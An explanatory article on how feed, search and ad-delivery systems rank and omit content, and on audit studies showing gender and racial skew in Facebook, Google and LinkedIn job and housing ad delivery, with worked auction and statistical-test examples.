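# Visibility and Ranking Choices as Consequential Actions of AI Systems

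## How automated systems decide what people see

A ranking choice is a system's selection of what to show, to whom and in what order. Social media feeds, search engines, online shops and advertising platforms make these choices constantly, usually without anyone reviewing the individual case. Each choice also determines what the system leaves out, which is harder to notice and can matter more.

When an employer rejects a woman's application for a job at a sawmill, both of them know that the employer has made a decision, and if she suspects that her sex was the reason, she knows whom to confront. Suppose instead that the employer advertises the job on a social network to every adult in the region, and the network's software shows the ad almost entirely to men. A woman who would have applied never hears of the job, so she has no rejection to contest and no reason to think that there was anything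 to contest.

For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali and colleagues bought job ads on Facebook and specified the same audience for each. Their ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. Ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and ads for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black. These were the most extreme results in the set, and they describe the researchers' own ads, not job ads in general. The researchers' targeting doesn't explain the differences, because it was identical for all three jobs. The differences arose afterwards, inside the platform.

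### From a large stock to a few places

These systems follow much the same plan everywhere because they all have to choose from a huge stock of items to fill a few places on one person's screen. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), a short primer, describes four stages. The platform first removes items that break its rules. It then picks candidates from the remaining items, which can number in the billions, using a method that needs little computation and examines no item closely. Next, a more computationally demanding model scores each candidate, and the score is meant to estimate the value of showing it to this person in this context. Finally, the platform adjusts the order for other reasons, such as avoiding a run of posts from one source. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a technical paper on recommender design, describes candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking as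 the standard sequence for industrial platforms, and lists monetization among the purposes of re-ranking.

X, formerly Twitter, has published enough of its code for outsiders to follow a single post through these stages. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, did so with the version that the company released in 2025. When a user opens the "For You" feed, the system gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and others from strangers. It drops duplicates, posts the user has already seen and anything older than 48 hours. For each post that survives, a model estimates 15 probabilities: that this user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. A weighted sum turns them into one score:

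score = (weight for a like × probability of a like) + (weight for a reply × probability of a reply) + …

The description that X (2026) published with a newer release gives the same formula. The predicted chances that the user will block or mute the author or report the post have negative weights.

The weights therefore determine what the system rewards, but all 30 are set to zero in the 2025 release, and the live values are withheld. In an invented example, a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report −100. Post A has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and practically no chance of a report, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. Post B has a 5% chance of a like, a 4% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report, so it scores 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.35. B ranks above A although it is half as likely to be liked. But if B is itself a reply, written by someone the user does not follow, its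 score changes. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 code by default multiplies such a post's score by 0.75 twice. This lowers B to about 0.197, just under A, and if only one place remains on the screen, the user will not see B.

Facebook's feed works similarly. Facebook's *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021) described how the system narrows thousands of candidate posts to a few hundred. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* (2026), the company's current public account, a lightweight model first cuts the posts from a person's friends, Pages and groups to about 500. Other models then predict how the person will react to each post, including how likely they are to scroll straight past it, and the system orders the posts by the resulting score. Separate systems pick the ads and suggested posts that appear in between.

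A search engine has less freedom because the query limits what it can sensibly return, but it works in similar stages. Google's *In-Depth Guide to How Google Search Works* (2025) lists three: crawling (finding and downloading pages), indexing (analysing and storing them) and serving (choosing and ordering results for a query). Google does not promise that a page will get through these stages, even if it follows all of Google's guidelines. In October 2023, Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president of Search, described the later stages of selection when he testified in the US government's antitrust case. Ranking began with tens of thousands of pages, and a combined score selected the top few hundred, Search Engine Land reported. RankBrain, a deep-learning component, then examined only the last 20 or 30. Search Engine Land's *Google may be about to widen the SEO playing field* (2026) reproduces testimony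 in which Nayak agreed that RankBrain was too expensive to run on hundreds or thousands of results.

Platforms score ads partly on how much advertisers bid. Whenever an ad slot opens, the platform holds an auction among the ads whose chosen audience includes the viewer. On Facebook, the winner depends on the bid, the ad's assessed quality and relevance, and the estimated action rate, which is the platform's prediction of how likely a person is to click or take another desired action. Google likewise ranks ads by bids, campaign goals and a quality score, according to *About the Display Network ad auction*. Each slot holds one ad, so the viewer sees only the winner there.

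### What the score stands for

A platform may want revenue, contented users who come back, or some civic good, but these goals don't help much in choosing between two posts for one person at one moment. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that nobody has a good way to measure how such a small choice affects a distant goal. Clicks, likes and viewing time are available immediately for every item, so the system maximizes those instead. A measurable quantity that a system maximizes in place of what its owner actually wants is a proxy objective. YouTube's was once the rate at which people clicked on videos. This encouraged clickbait thumbnails, and in 2012 the company switched to expected watch time, which is a better proxy.

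The predictions rest heavily on other people's behaviour. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper on recommender systems and authenticity, calls this reasoning actuarial. An insurer prices a driver's policy from the accidents of similar drivers, and a feed estimates a person's interest in a post from how similar users responded to similar posts. A woman might therefore miss the sawmill job ad because of how other women responded to other ads, regardless of how she would have responded to this one.

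### Omission

People have limited attention, so showing them some items means leaving out others. Narayanan notes that, according to Instagram, its users in 2016 saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. Systems discard items at every stage, but evaluate them more fully at some stages than at others. X's 48-hour limit removes posts regardless of their content. A post that the candidate search fails to retrieve never receives a score, so nobody can later check how it compared with the posts the user saw. In the system Nayak described, a page ranked fortieth did not receive RankBrain's closer evaluation because computing power costs money. Only items that reached the scoring model and ranked too low were left out after anything like a comparison on merit.

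Whether a user sees a post depends on the other posts competing for space in the feed. X designed its newer model so that the engagement it predicts for a post does not depend on the others in the batch. Even so, a post with the same predicted engagement can appear at the top of the feed when there are few competing posts and go unseen when there are many.

A feed leaves out thousands of items each time someone opens it, so being left out cannot be a wrong in itself. The objection has to be to something more specific, such as why items are left out or whose items are left out most often. Platforms can also deliberately demote an item, which means making it less visible without removing it, often without telling its author.

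### The parties, and what each can see

A job rejection involves two parties, while a ranking choice can involve up to four: the advertiser or author who wants an item seen, the platform, the viewer, and the person whose item the system passes over. The sawmill applicant would have been a viewer. A carpenter whose profile appears on the fifth page of results for "carpenter" has been passed over, and she is, in effect, the item. Both lose work, but a remedy for one may not help the other.

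Viewers, authors, advertisers and platforms also know very different amounts about how content is distributed. Viewers can't see what the system chose not to show them. Authors can see that few people read a post, but reach normally varies so much that low readership is weak evidence that the system demoted it. Advertisers get more information. In 2019 Facebook broke down an ad's results by age, gender and location, but not by race, so an employer could have noticed that an ad's audience was 90% male but had no direct way to notice that it was 75% Black. Only the platform can see the whole process, and even its engineers may never have checked how it treats a particular group.

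Responsibility is just as divided. In advertising, it is split mainly between targeting, the advertiser's choice of which people are eligible to see an ad, and delivery, the platform's choice of which eligible people actually see it. An employer who ticks "men only" excludes women by targeting. In the sawmill example, the employer targeted everyone, and the exclusion happened in delivery. Advertising platforms do not let US advertisers target housing, job or credit ads by demographic group, but *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) points out that these controls do not counter the skew that delivery introduces.

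Skew is the difference in make-up between the audience that saw an item and the audience that could have seen it. If women are half of the eligible audience and a tenth of the people who saw an ad, the skew is 40 percentage points. The make-up of the eligible audience is usually harder to determine. Corpus and Koenecke worked with a US state agency that advertised help for small businesses on Google Search and wanted men and women to see its ads in equal numbers, in line with the state's population. The ads went disproportionately to users whom Google had labelled male, so the campaign failed by the agency's own standard. But search ads go to people who type particular words, and if more men than women were searching for business grants, Google's delivery caused only part of the gap. The results of Ali and colleagues are less open to this doubt because their study compared ads that ran at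 the same time and were targeted at the same audience.

### Counting who saw what

The size of a skew also depends on whether one counts impressions or reach. An impression is one showing of an item, and reach is the number of different people who saw it. Google's *Unique Reach* gives the example of someone who sees the same ad on a phone, a desktop computer and a tablet, which counts as three impressions but only one person reached. The two measures can show opposite skews. If an ad appears ten times to each of 100 women and once to each of 900 men, women account for 53% of the impressions but 10% of the reach. Reach is more informative for a job ad, where one showing may be enough to prompt an application, and Ali and colleagues used it. Corpus and Koenecke measured delivery in impressions, so their percentages are not directly comparable with those of the Facebook study.

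Neither number measures whether anyone paid attention. Google's definition of an impression includes some cases where only part of the ad appears. Position matters too, and Meta lists a post's place in the feed among the signals it uses to predict whether someone will scroll past. Ranking researchers therefore use the term "exposure" for the attention an item can be expected to receive, given where and how often the system shows it. If a search shows one carpenter at the top of the page and another at the bottom, each may get one impression, but the first gets much more exposure.

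### The question of duties

An employer who rejects an applicant must not discriminate, and in some settings must also give reasons or hear an appeal. These duties assume that someone considered a particular person and reached a conclusion. In the sawmill case, the woman also does not get the job, but no one considered her. A prediction, a bid and a shortage of places produced the outcome.

The legal definition of a decision only partly settles when the result of an automated selection process should carry the duties attached to an explicit decision. No platform could give reasons for each of the thousands of things it did not show someone this morning, and a single omission may do little harm. A woman who was not shown an ad for a sawmill job might have heard about it from a neighbour or seen the ad the next day. But the same software handles every eligible person, so a slight skew in its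 predictions can keep a job ad from most of the women in a region without giving any one of them a complaint she could articulate. If duties do apply, it must also be settled whether they fall on the employer, who chose the audience, or on the platform, which chose who within that audience saw the ad.

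## How ad auctions skew who sees an ad

Meta's ad auction awards each free slot to the ad with the highest total value. Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, give the formula:

total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for a result, such as a click. Most advertisers give Meta a budget and an objective, and Meta bids on individual viewers for them by a method they can't observe closely. A machine-learning model predicts the estimated action rate, which is the probability that a given viewer will take the desired action. The quality score reflects whether the ad looks like a scam or clickbait, or has poor images. Meta's *Bidding overview*, a guide for developers, calls the combination of bidding strategy, bid amount and probability an "effective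 bid". Facebook's 2019 public explanation put the viewer's likely interest under quality and relevance instead, but in both accounts the ad's overall score depends on a prediction about the viewer.

Multiplying the bid by the action rate gives the average value to the advertiser of showing the ad once. In the invented example below, an employer bids for clicks on a job ad that has a quality score of zero.

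| Viewer | Employer's bid | Predicted action rate | Job ad's score | Best rival's score | Viewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2.00 | 3.0% | 0.060 | 0.055 | Job ad |
| B | $2.00 | 2.5% | 0.050 | 0.055 | Rival ad |
| C | $2.00 | 3.0% | 0.060 | 0.070 | Rival ad |
| C, after a higher bid | $2.40 | 3.0% | 0.072 | 0.070 | Job ad |

Viewer A sees the job ad. Viewer B will never see it while the numbers stay the same, even though B's predicted rate is only half a percentage point lower.

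In practice the rivals change from slot to slot, which makes the cut-off less sharp. If the best rival's score were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.045 and 0.065, the job ad would win 75% of A's slots and 25% of B's. A's predicted rate is a fifth higher than B's, but A is three times as likely to see the ad in any one slot. B might still see it eventually, but the employer's budget will often run out first. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) notes that budgets are generally too small to reach everyone in the chosen audience, so Facebook shows the ad to a subset that it does not pick at random.

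Viewer C is as likely to click as A but doesn't see the ad because another advertiser will pay more to reach C. The employer can fix this by bidding more, if it can afford to. Skew can therefore come from predicted relevance, competition for the viewer or the size of the budget. Average differences in predictions or prices between men and women, or between Black and white users, are enough to cause it, even if no one intends to exclude a group.

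### Separating delivery from targeting

Researchers suspected this before anyone had demonstrated it. When the US housing department sued Facebook in 2019, the company responded that the department had "no evidence" that Facebook's ad delivery systems helped create discrimination. *Discrimination through optimization*, the study behind the lumber and taxi ads described earlier, provided such evidence the same year. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought hundreds of ads as ordinary advertisers, spending over $8,500, and the ads together appeared millions of times.

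They ran ads with the same budget and the same kind of audience, changing only one thing between them. The ads ran at the same time because different people are online at different hours. For many of the tests, they generated 20 lists of a million random North American phone numbers, and Facebook matched about 220,000 users to each list. Using separate lists let them run several copies of an ad without the copies bidding against each other. They compared the ads' audiences with one another rather than with an even split of men and women, since men and women may use Facebook at different rates.

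The researchers ran an ad about bodybuilding and an ad about cosmetics, without targeting either by gender. On average, men made up over 75% of the people who saw the bodybuilding ad, and women made up over 90% of those who saw the cosmetics ad. To find out which part of the ads caused the gap, the researchers reduced both to a link and a blank picture. The audience was then 48% male for the bodybuilding ad and 40% male for the cosmetics ad. Restoring the headline and text changed little, but restoring the picture brought back the full gap. When the researchers swapped the pictures, the ad with bodybuilding text and a cosmetics picture went mainly to women, while the ad with cosmetics text and a bodybuilding picture reached a roughly even audience.

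The evidence suggests that viewers' reactions did not cause the skew. A system that learns from clicks would show a bodybuilding ad to more men if the first men to see it clicked and the first women did not. But the skew was present from the start of each run, before Facebook had many reactions to learn from. The researchers also swapped the pictures on ads that had been running for over six hours. The audiences almost completely reversed within a short time, although men's and women's click rates did not change enough to explain the reversal.

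### Pictures that nobody could see

To exclude the effect of viewers' reactions, Ali and colleagues took five pictures that would stereotypically interest men and five that would stereotypically interest women, and made them about 98% transparent. Each looked like a white square on a screen, but the image data remained in the file. They ran ads with these pictures alongside ads with the visible originals and with five truly blank pictures, all with the same text and links.

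The hidden pictures changed who saw the ads. When the ads targeted every adult Facebook user in the US, the people who saw them were about 60% male for the masculine pictures and about 45% male for the feminine ones. With the smaller phone-number lists, the gap was narrower, at roughly 43% and 39%, perhaps because the system had fewer people to choose from. In both cases, the researchers could not distinguish the audience of a hidden picture from that of its visible original.

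People cannot respond differently to pictures that look the same to them. The most likely explanation is that Facebook's software classified the image and used the result to predict who would find the ad relevant. The test shows that a skew can arise without viewers' reactions, but it doesn't show that those reactions never matter or how the classifier worked. The researchers ran this test with the objective of reaching as many people as possible, because when they asked Facebook to maximize clicks, its software restored the contrast and made the pictures visible. The picture therefore affected who saw the ad even though the advertiser had not asked for clicks.

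### Job and housing ads

Facebook reports where people saw an ad but not their race, so the researchers inferred race from location. North Carolina publishes its voter records, which include each voter's name, address and self-reported race. The researchers built lists that contained only white voters from some media markets, such as Raleigh–Durham, and only Black voters from others, such as Charlotte. They then counted each viewer in Raleigh–Durham as white and each viewer in Charlotte as Black. They could also reverse the lists, using Black voters from Raleigh–Durham and white voters from Charlotte, to check that they were not mistaking a difference between places for a difference between races.

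About 10% of the ads reached people outside the chosen markets, whose race the researchers could not infer, and the lists covered only people registered as Black or white. But the share of ads delivered outside those markets was similar whatever the ad was about, so it is unlikely to explain the differences between ads.

In a first trial, an ad for a list of the year's best albums reached an audience that was 45% white, compared with 80% for country albums and 13% for hip-hop. Such gaps are harder to defend for job ads than for music ads, where they could simply reflect relevance if tastes differ that much. The researchers advertised 11 occupations, each with five pictures: a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman, and a scene without people. Averaged over the five pictures, the lumber ads still skewed strongly towards men and white users, while the janitor ads reached an audience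 that was over 65% female and over 75% Black. The supermarket and taxi ads fit the same pattern.

Competition from other ads cannot explain these differences. The lumber and taxi ads had the same eligible audience, ran at the same time and had the same budget, so they faced the same competition. If Facebook had ignored their content, they would have reached similar audiences, though not necessarily balanced ones. Most of the 55 possible comparisons between jobs also remained statistically significant after a correction for the chance differences that can arise from testing many pairs.

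The housing ads show why skew has to be measured against another ad. They varied in whether the property was for sale or for rent and in whether it sounded cheap or luxurious. Some reached an audience that was over 72% Black, and others one that was about 51% Black. A generic ad that linked to Google, run at the same time and targeted at the same people, reached an audience that was roughly 72% Black. Relative to that ad, Facebook had steered the housing ads with 51% Black audiences away from Black users, even though those audiences look balanced on their own. The researchers found little gender skew in the housing ads.

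Ali and colleagues tested only their own ads and could not say which features of a job or housing ad caused the skew. They also did not examine whether the people who saw a job ad were better qualified for the job than those who did not see it. They did not treat skew as wrong in itself. A cosmetics ad that goes mostly to women, for example, may reinforce a stereotype but is unlikely to raise a legal problem.

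### Competition for expensive viewers

An ad can reach fewer women than men even when its content appeals to women. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) analysed a Facebook ad for a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The ad ran in 191 countries in 2016 and was open to all men and women over 18. Facebook showed it about 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women, a lead of 28% for men. Among people aged 35 to 44, the lead was 45%. The gap in the number of people reached was larger still, because women who saw the ad tended to see it more times than men did.

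Women who saw the ad clicked on 0.167% of showings and men on 0.131%, so a lack of interest among women doesn't explain why it reached fewer of them. Women also used Facebook more actively than men, so there was no shortage of women to show it to. Lambrecht and Tucker then considered whether the system had learned local prejudice. They compared countries by women's employment and education, by a World Bank index of gender equality and by national income, and none of these predicted how many fewer women than men the ad reached. When they counted impressions instead, two of the measures became statistically significant, but in opposite directions: the gap was wider where more women worked and narrower where more women had secondary schooling.

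The remaining explanation was price. Facebook advised advertisers to bid about 5 cents more to reach women than men, when its average recommendation was 45 cents, and women between 25 and 44 were especially expensive. The website had set the same maximum bid for everyone, at first 20 cents a click, so it would have lost the auctions for the women other advertisers valued most. Because it paid only for clicks from auctions it won, the price explanation is compatible with its paying almost exactly the same for men's and women's clicks, about 12 cents.

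Data from an online retailer suggested why advertising to women costs more. Among people who clicked on its ads, women were more likely than men to put something in their shopping basket, so the retailer had good reason to pay more for a woman's click. A retailer can therefore outbid an advertiser promoting engineering careers for the chance to reach women, even if neither has any view about women in engineering.

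The click rates are weaker evidence than they appear, because the women who saw the ad were not a random sample of women. If the ad needed a higher predicted action rate to win a woman's slot, the women who saw it would tend to be those most likely to click. This is consistent with the price explanation, but little can then be inferred from their click rate about the women who were not shown the ad. Facebook might also have underestimated women's interest from the start, since the transparent pictures show that it made such predictions before anyone had clicked. Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence on competition suggestive, not conclusive, because they could not see the algorithm or the other advertisers' bids.

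The researchers repeated the test in the US on three more platforms, and men received more impressions on each. Twitter showed the ad 66,243 times to men and 52,363 times to women. On Google's display network the figures were 38,000 and 26,817, although the researchers had to target keywords there such as "engineering careers", which may have made the eligible audience more male. Instagram had by far the largest relative gap, with 9,595 impressions for men and 1,560 for women. A click there cost $1.74 for women and $0.95 for men. Instagram was also the only platform where men clicked more often than women, so price and predicted interest may both have contributed to the gap.

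Ali and colleagues tested the competition hypothesis more directly by varying an ad's budget while keeping its picture, text and audience settings the same, so predicted relevance should not have varied. They ran the ad several times at each daily limit of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50. Men made up over 55% of the audience at the lowest budgets and under 45% at the highest. This fits the explanation that women, like viewer C in the table, were harder to win in the auction, so a larger budget reached more of them. The pattern appeared when the ad targeted the phone-number lists and was stronger when it targeted all US users.

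The budget has a modest effect compared with the pictures. It moved the share of men by a little over 10 percentage points, whereas the bodybuilding and cosmetics ads differed by about 65. For a small employer the two effects can add up, because relevance also affects price. Facebook told advertisers at the time that an ad with a higher relevance score would cost less to deliver, so an employer must pay extra for each person the model predicts is unlikely to respond. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* recounts an earlier finding of the same effect in politics. Facebook could charge two campaigns very different amounts to reach the same people at the same time, depending on whether its models rated the politician's leanings as a match for the audience's.

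### The people in the picture

Job ads often show a worker, and employers who want a more diverse workforce may choose that worker carefully. In 2019 it was unclear whether the person pictured affected who was shown the ad. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with over $2,800 of Facebook ads. They put each of 100 stock photographs, balanced by the age, gender and race of the person shown, into an otherwise identical ad for a career guide. They inferred the audience's race by adapting the voter-record method to use Florida and North Carolina instead of neighbouring markets within one state. This cut the share of stray deliveries from about 10% to under 1%.

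The audience was 73.8% Black for ads that pictured Black people and 56.3% Black for ads that pictured white people. Ads that pictured children went more to women, who made up 59.4% of the audience. Viewers did not always resemble the person pictured, since ads showing teenage girls and young women went disproportionately to men, especially men over 55.

Stock photographs also differ in clothing, lighting and expression, and the software might have responded to any of these. The researchers therefore used an image generator to create five artificial faces and varied the apparent age, gender and race of each while keeping the rest of the picture as constant as they could. The racial pattern remained. Ads with Black adult faces reached an audience that was 81% Black on average, compared with 50% for ads with white adult faces. The control was not perfect, since making a face look female, for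 instance, tended to give it a broader smile.

Finally, Kaplan and colleagues put the artificial faces in ads for the 11 occupations from the 2019 study. The lumber ad's audience was 55% Black when the ad showed a Black man's face and 28% Black when it showed a white man's face. Across all the jobs, a Black face raised the Black share of the audience by about 10 percentage points. The gender of the face had no consistent effect on the share of women. The occupation still strongly affected who saw the ad. An employer can use a picture to counteract part of the racial skew, and one who always pictures white workers probably adds to it. Meta told Gizmodo that the research highlighted an industry-wide concern and that the company was building technology to address the problem.

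*Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook* (2023) examined real employers' active campaigns for truck drivers, nurses and other jobs, and found many that pictured people of only one apparent gender. The paper warns that ad delivery could amplify such choices. That risk is better established for race than for gender, because the experiment with artificial faces found no consistent gender effect. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) had a similar concern, so it ran college ads first with neutral pictures and then with the schools' own.

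On Instagram, the way an ad's picture is cropped can affect who sees it as much as the person pictured does. In *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising*, Sehgal and Svirsky (2024) advertised wedding photography with matched pictures of lighter- and darker-skinned models. Some pictures were wide shots, and others were close-ups that made skin colour more prominent. All the ads had the same caption and targeting. Women made up over 80% of those who saw the wide shots, regardless of the models' skin colour. They made up 52.5% of those who saw the close-ups of darker-skinned models and 39.2% of those who saw the close-ups of lighter-skinned models.

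Viewers also contributed to the skew in this experiment. About 18% of viewers liked the wide shots, regardless of the models' skin colour. For close-ups, the figure was 30.8% when the models were lighter-skinned and 24.1% when they were darker-skinned. Adjusting for viewers' age and gender barely reduced this difference, but the researchers could not adjust for race, so Meta's choice of audience may still have played a part. Meta also offers a tool that moves an advertiser's money towards whichever ads get more engagement. When pictures of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned models shared a budget, the tool spent about 64% of it on the lighter-skinned models, so the skew affected who appeared in ads as well as who saw them.

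### What still holds

The Facebook figures for job and housing ads predate a system Meta added to adjust the delivery of housing, job and credit ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) audits that system. The audit still starts from the 2019 finding that neutral targeting does not guarantee neutral delivery, and still uses paired ads to isolate the platform's effect on delivery.

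More recent evidence comes from Google Search. In 2024, the state agency that worked with Corpus and Koenecke ran two campaigns for 31 weeks with the same ads, keywords, region and average daily budget. It set one to maximize clicks on the ad and the other to maximize conversions, which here meant further clicks on useful links within the agency's website. Among viewers whom Google had labelled male or female, men received 55% of the impressions in the first campaign, and the skew persisted throughout. In the second, they received 48.6%, with no consistent skew from week to week.

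The difference between the two campaigns probably comes from their objectives. In the campaign that maximized clicks, men clicked more often than women, so showing the ad to more men would have served that goal. In the other campaign, women were slightly more likely to convert. If more men than women were searching for business grants, that would not readily explain the difference, because it would have affected both campaigns. Price also mattered. When the agency ran separate campaigns for men and women in early 2025, a thousand impressions cost more for women. Corpus and Koenecke could not isolate the cause because Google does not reveal how its auctions produce their results.

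They do, however, distinguish a model's prediction from the behaviour it predicts. If groups really differ in how often they click, even a perfectly accurate model would skew delivery. If viewer B's true chance of clicking on the job ad is 2.5%, improving the model will not get B the ad.

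## How audits separate discrimination from relevance

If men and women respond to an ad at different rates, a platform can defend a skewed audience as a matter of relevance. Lumber companies employ mostly men, so a lumber job ad shown mostly to men may have reached the people most likely to want the work and be able to do it. This defence combines a claim about interest (fewer women would click) with a claim about qualification (fewer women have the experience the job needs).

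The claim about qualification is harder to dismiss. US employment law lets advertisers prefer people who meet the genuine requirements of a job. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, expected platforms to use this as a defense if challenged over skewed delivery of job ads. The lumber and supermarket ads of Ali and colleagues can't rebut that defense because the two jobs require different skills, so their audiences might differ even if a platform selected them only by skill.

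### What the early findings left open

The first studies of skewed ads could not address this argument because they could not establish who or what had caused the skew. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney reported that Google searches for names given mainly to Black babies were more likely to bring up an ad suggesting an arrest record than searches for names given mainly to white babies. Two years later Datta, Tschantz and Datta found that Google accounts set to female received fewer ads related to high-paying jobs than accounts set to male.

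Each result has several possible explanations. The advertiser might have requested it, for instance by bidding on particular names or targeting men. Other advertisers might have outbid the recruiter to reach women. Google's software might have learned the pattern from earlier clicks. The researchers were observing other people's ads, so they didn't know what the advertisers had requested or whom they were bidding against. As Imana and colleagues point out, neither study could separate the effect of the platform's algorithm from the effects of competition or users' own activity.

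The cause of a skew matters because different causes need different remedies. Limits on targeting do nothing about a skew that comes from prices or predictions. Ali and colleagues later ruled out targeting and competition as causes, which left the defence that the skew reflected relevance.

### Similar jobs with different workforces

Imana and colleagues also used paired ads, but they chose vacancies with similar requirements at employers whose existing staff differed in gender. Anyone who can deliver pizza for Domino's can probably deliver groceries for Instacart, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. If a platform chose who saw the ads based only on qualifications, both ads should reach about the same proportion of women, but the proportions might differ if its algorithm had learned which sex usually responds to each company.

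They chose two more pairs in the same way. For software engineers they used Nvidia, where women made up 19% of all staff and perhaps as little as 14% of technical staff, and Netflix, where women held 35% of technical jobs. For sales staff they used a car dealership and a jeweller. Nationally, women held 17.9% of sales jobs at car dealers and 62% at jewellery shops. Some of these figures are only rough guides. The Domino's figure, for example, comes from a British pay-gap report, although the ads ran in North Carolina.

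Only some of the people a job ad targets are qualified for the job, and only some of those are online while the ad is running. The researchers could not observe what share of this last group was female, but they didn't need to, because both ads drew on the same group and should have reached similar proportions of women. The same reasoning applies to jobs that few people could do. The few North Carolina voters who could work as engineers at Nvidia are roughly the same people who could work as engineers at Netflix.

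Unlike Facebook, LinkedIn reported viewers' county but not their gender, so the researchers adapted the voter-record method. They uploaded lists of North Carolina voters that contained only men from half of the state's counties and only women from the other half, then inferred each viewer's gender from their county. They swapped the halves for some runs. LinkedIn matched about 12% of the names to accounts.

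Each pair ran three times on each platform in February 2021, generally with a new list of people so that the platform could not reuse data from earlier runs. The ads cost up to $50 each, had neutral wording and logos or office pictures, and linked to real vacancies. The researchers first used the conversion objective, with which the platform looks for people likely to act on the ad, because they thought most employers would choose it.

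### Working the test once

Two ads will rarely reach exactly the same proportion of women, even if the platform treats them identically. To judge whether a gap was larger than chance would explain, Imana and colleagues used a standard test for the difference between two proportions:

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the proportions of women in the two audiences, n₁ and n₂ are their sizes, and s is the proportion of women in both audiences combined. The top of the fraction is the gap between s₁ and s₂, and the bottom is the gap that chance would typically produce. If the platform treats the ads alike, Z will fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time, so the researchers counted values beyond 1.96 as statistically significant.

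They published the counts from one LinkedIn run of the driver ads:

| Ad | Impressions, men | Impressions, women | Total | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instacart | 194 | 232 | 426 | 54.5% |
| Domino's | 241 | 233 | 474 | 49.2% |
| Both | 435 | 465 | 900 | 51.7% |

The gap is 0.545 − 0.492 = 0.053, or 5.3 percentage points. The denominator is √[0.517 × 0.483 × (1/426 + 1/474)] ≈ 0.033, so Z ≈ 1.59. The Instacart ad went to relatively more women, as the researchers had predicted for a platform that reproduced the existing workforces, but the gap was too small to rule out chance.

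That does not show that LinkedIn treated the ads equally. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −1 to 12 percentage points, which is consistent with no skew or a substantial one. With the same proportions, the result would have been significant if the two ads had received about 1,370 impressions with a known gender instead of 900.

The formula also assumes that each observation is independent, but these counts are of impressions, and the same person can be counted more than once. Repeated showings make the evidence look stronger than it is, and only the platform knows how many there were.

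### Facebook and LinkedIn

The table shows how many of the three runs for each pair produced a significant gap. Facebook appears twice because the researchers ran its ads again with the reach objective, which is meant to show an ad to as many people as possible.

| Pair | Facebook, conversion | Facebook, reach | LinkedIn, conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers: Domino's and Instacart | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
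| Engineers: Nvidia and Netflix | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales: cars and jewellery | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

With the conversion objective, Facebook's delivery matched the existing workforces in every pair. The Instacart, Netflix and jewellery ads reached relatively more women than the ads they were paired with. For the sales jobs, Z was 11 or more. A 5.3-point gap like the one on LinkedIn would need more than 40,000 impressions to produce a Z of 11, which a pair of ads with a combined budget of $100 is unlikely to have had. Facebook's gaps were therefore almost certainly much larger than LinkedIn's.

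How far this weakens the qualification defence depends on how well the researchers matched the jobs. The drivers are the most convincing pair. A car dealer might want different experience from a jeweller, and engineers at a chip maker and a streaming service may need different specialisms. But Facebook's skew appeared in all three pairs, and in each it followed the gender of the people already doing the job. Differences in qualification could explain this only if they matched the gender makeup of the existing workforce in every pair.

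The design does not rule out a difference in interest between women and men. Women may have been more likely to apply to Instacart than to Domino's, perhaps because they knew other women who worked there, and accurate click predictions would then have produced the same skew. Imana and colleagues do not try to disprove this, but argue that the likelihood of responding is not a qualification, so a platform may not be entitled to use it to decide who hears about a job, even if doing so increases engagement. An audit can establish that qualifications do not account for a skew, but counting impressions cannot settle whether predicted interest is a legally and morally acceptable reason for it.

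The reach runs help show whether the employer or the platform chose to rely on predicted interest. When an employer asks for conversions, the platform can say it was told to favour likely applicants, but a request for reach includes no such instruction. On Facebook, the gaps narrowed for all three kinds of job under the reach objective, so the employer's choice of objective probably contributed to the skew. But seven of the nine runs still produced a significant gap, which the platform can't easily blame on the employer's instructions.

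### What the LinkedIn result means

Only one of the nine LinkedIn runs crossed the threshold, with a Z of 2.15. Even with no skew, nine independent tests at this threshold would produce at least one false positive about 37% of the time, so a single weak positive is poor evidence of a problem. The direction of the skew is also unclear, because the paper describes it as the opposite of what the researchers expected but then says that more women saw the jewellery ad, which is what they did expect.

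The other eight results show that LinkedIn had no skew as large as Facebook's in these ads, but they are much less informative about smaller skews. LinkedIn withholds viewers' locations in any county where an ad reached two or fewer people, so in the run with published counts, gender could not be determined for 31% to 44% of impressions. The researchers thought this was unlikely to distort the comparison, but it made their samples much smaller. In the driver example, a true gap of 6.5 points had only about an even chance of producing a significant result. Detecting a gap half as large would take roughly four times as many viewers, and the whole study had already cost nearly $5,000.

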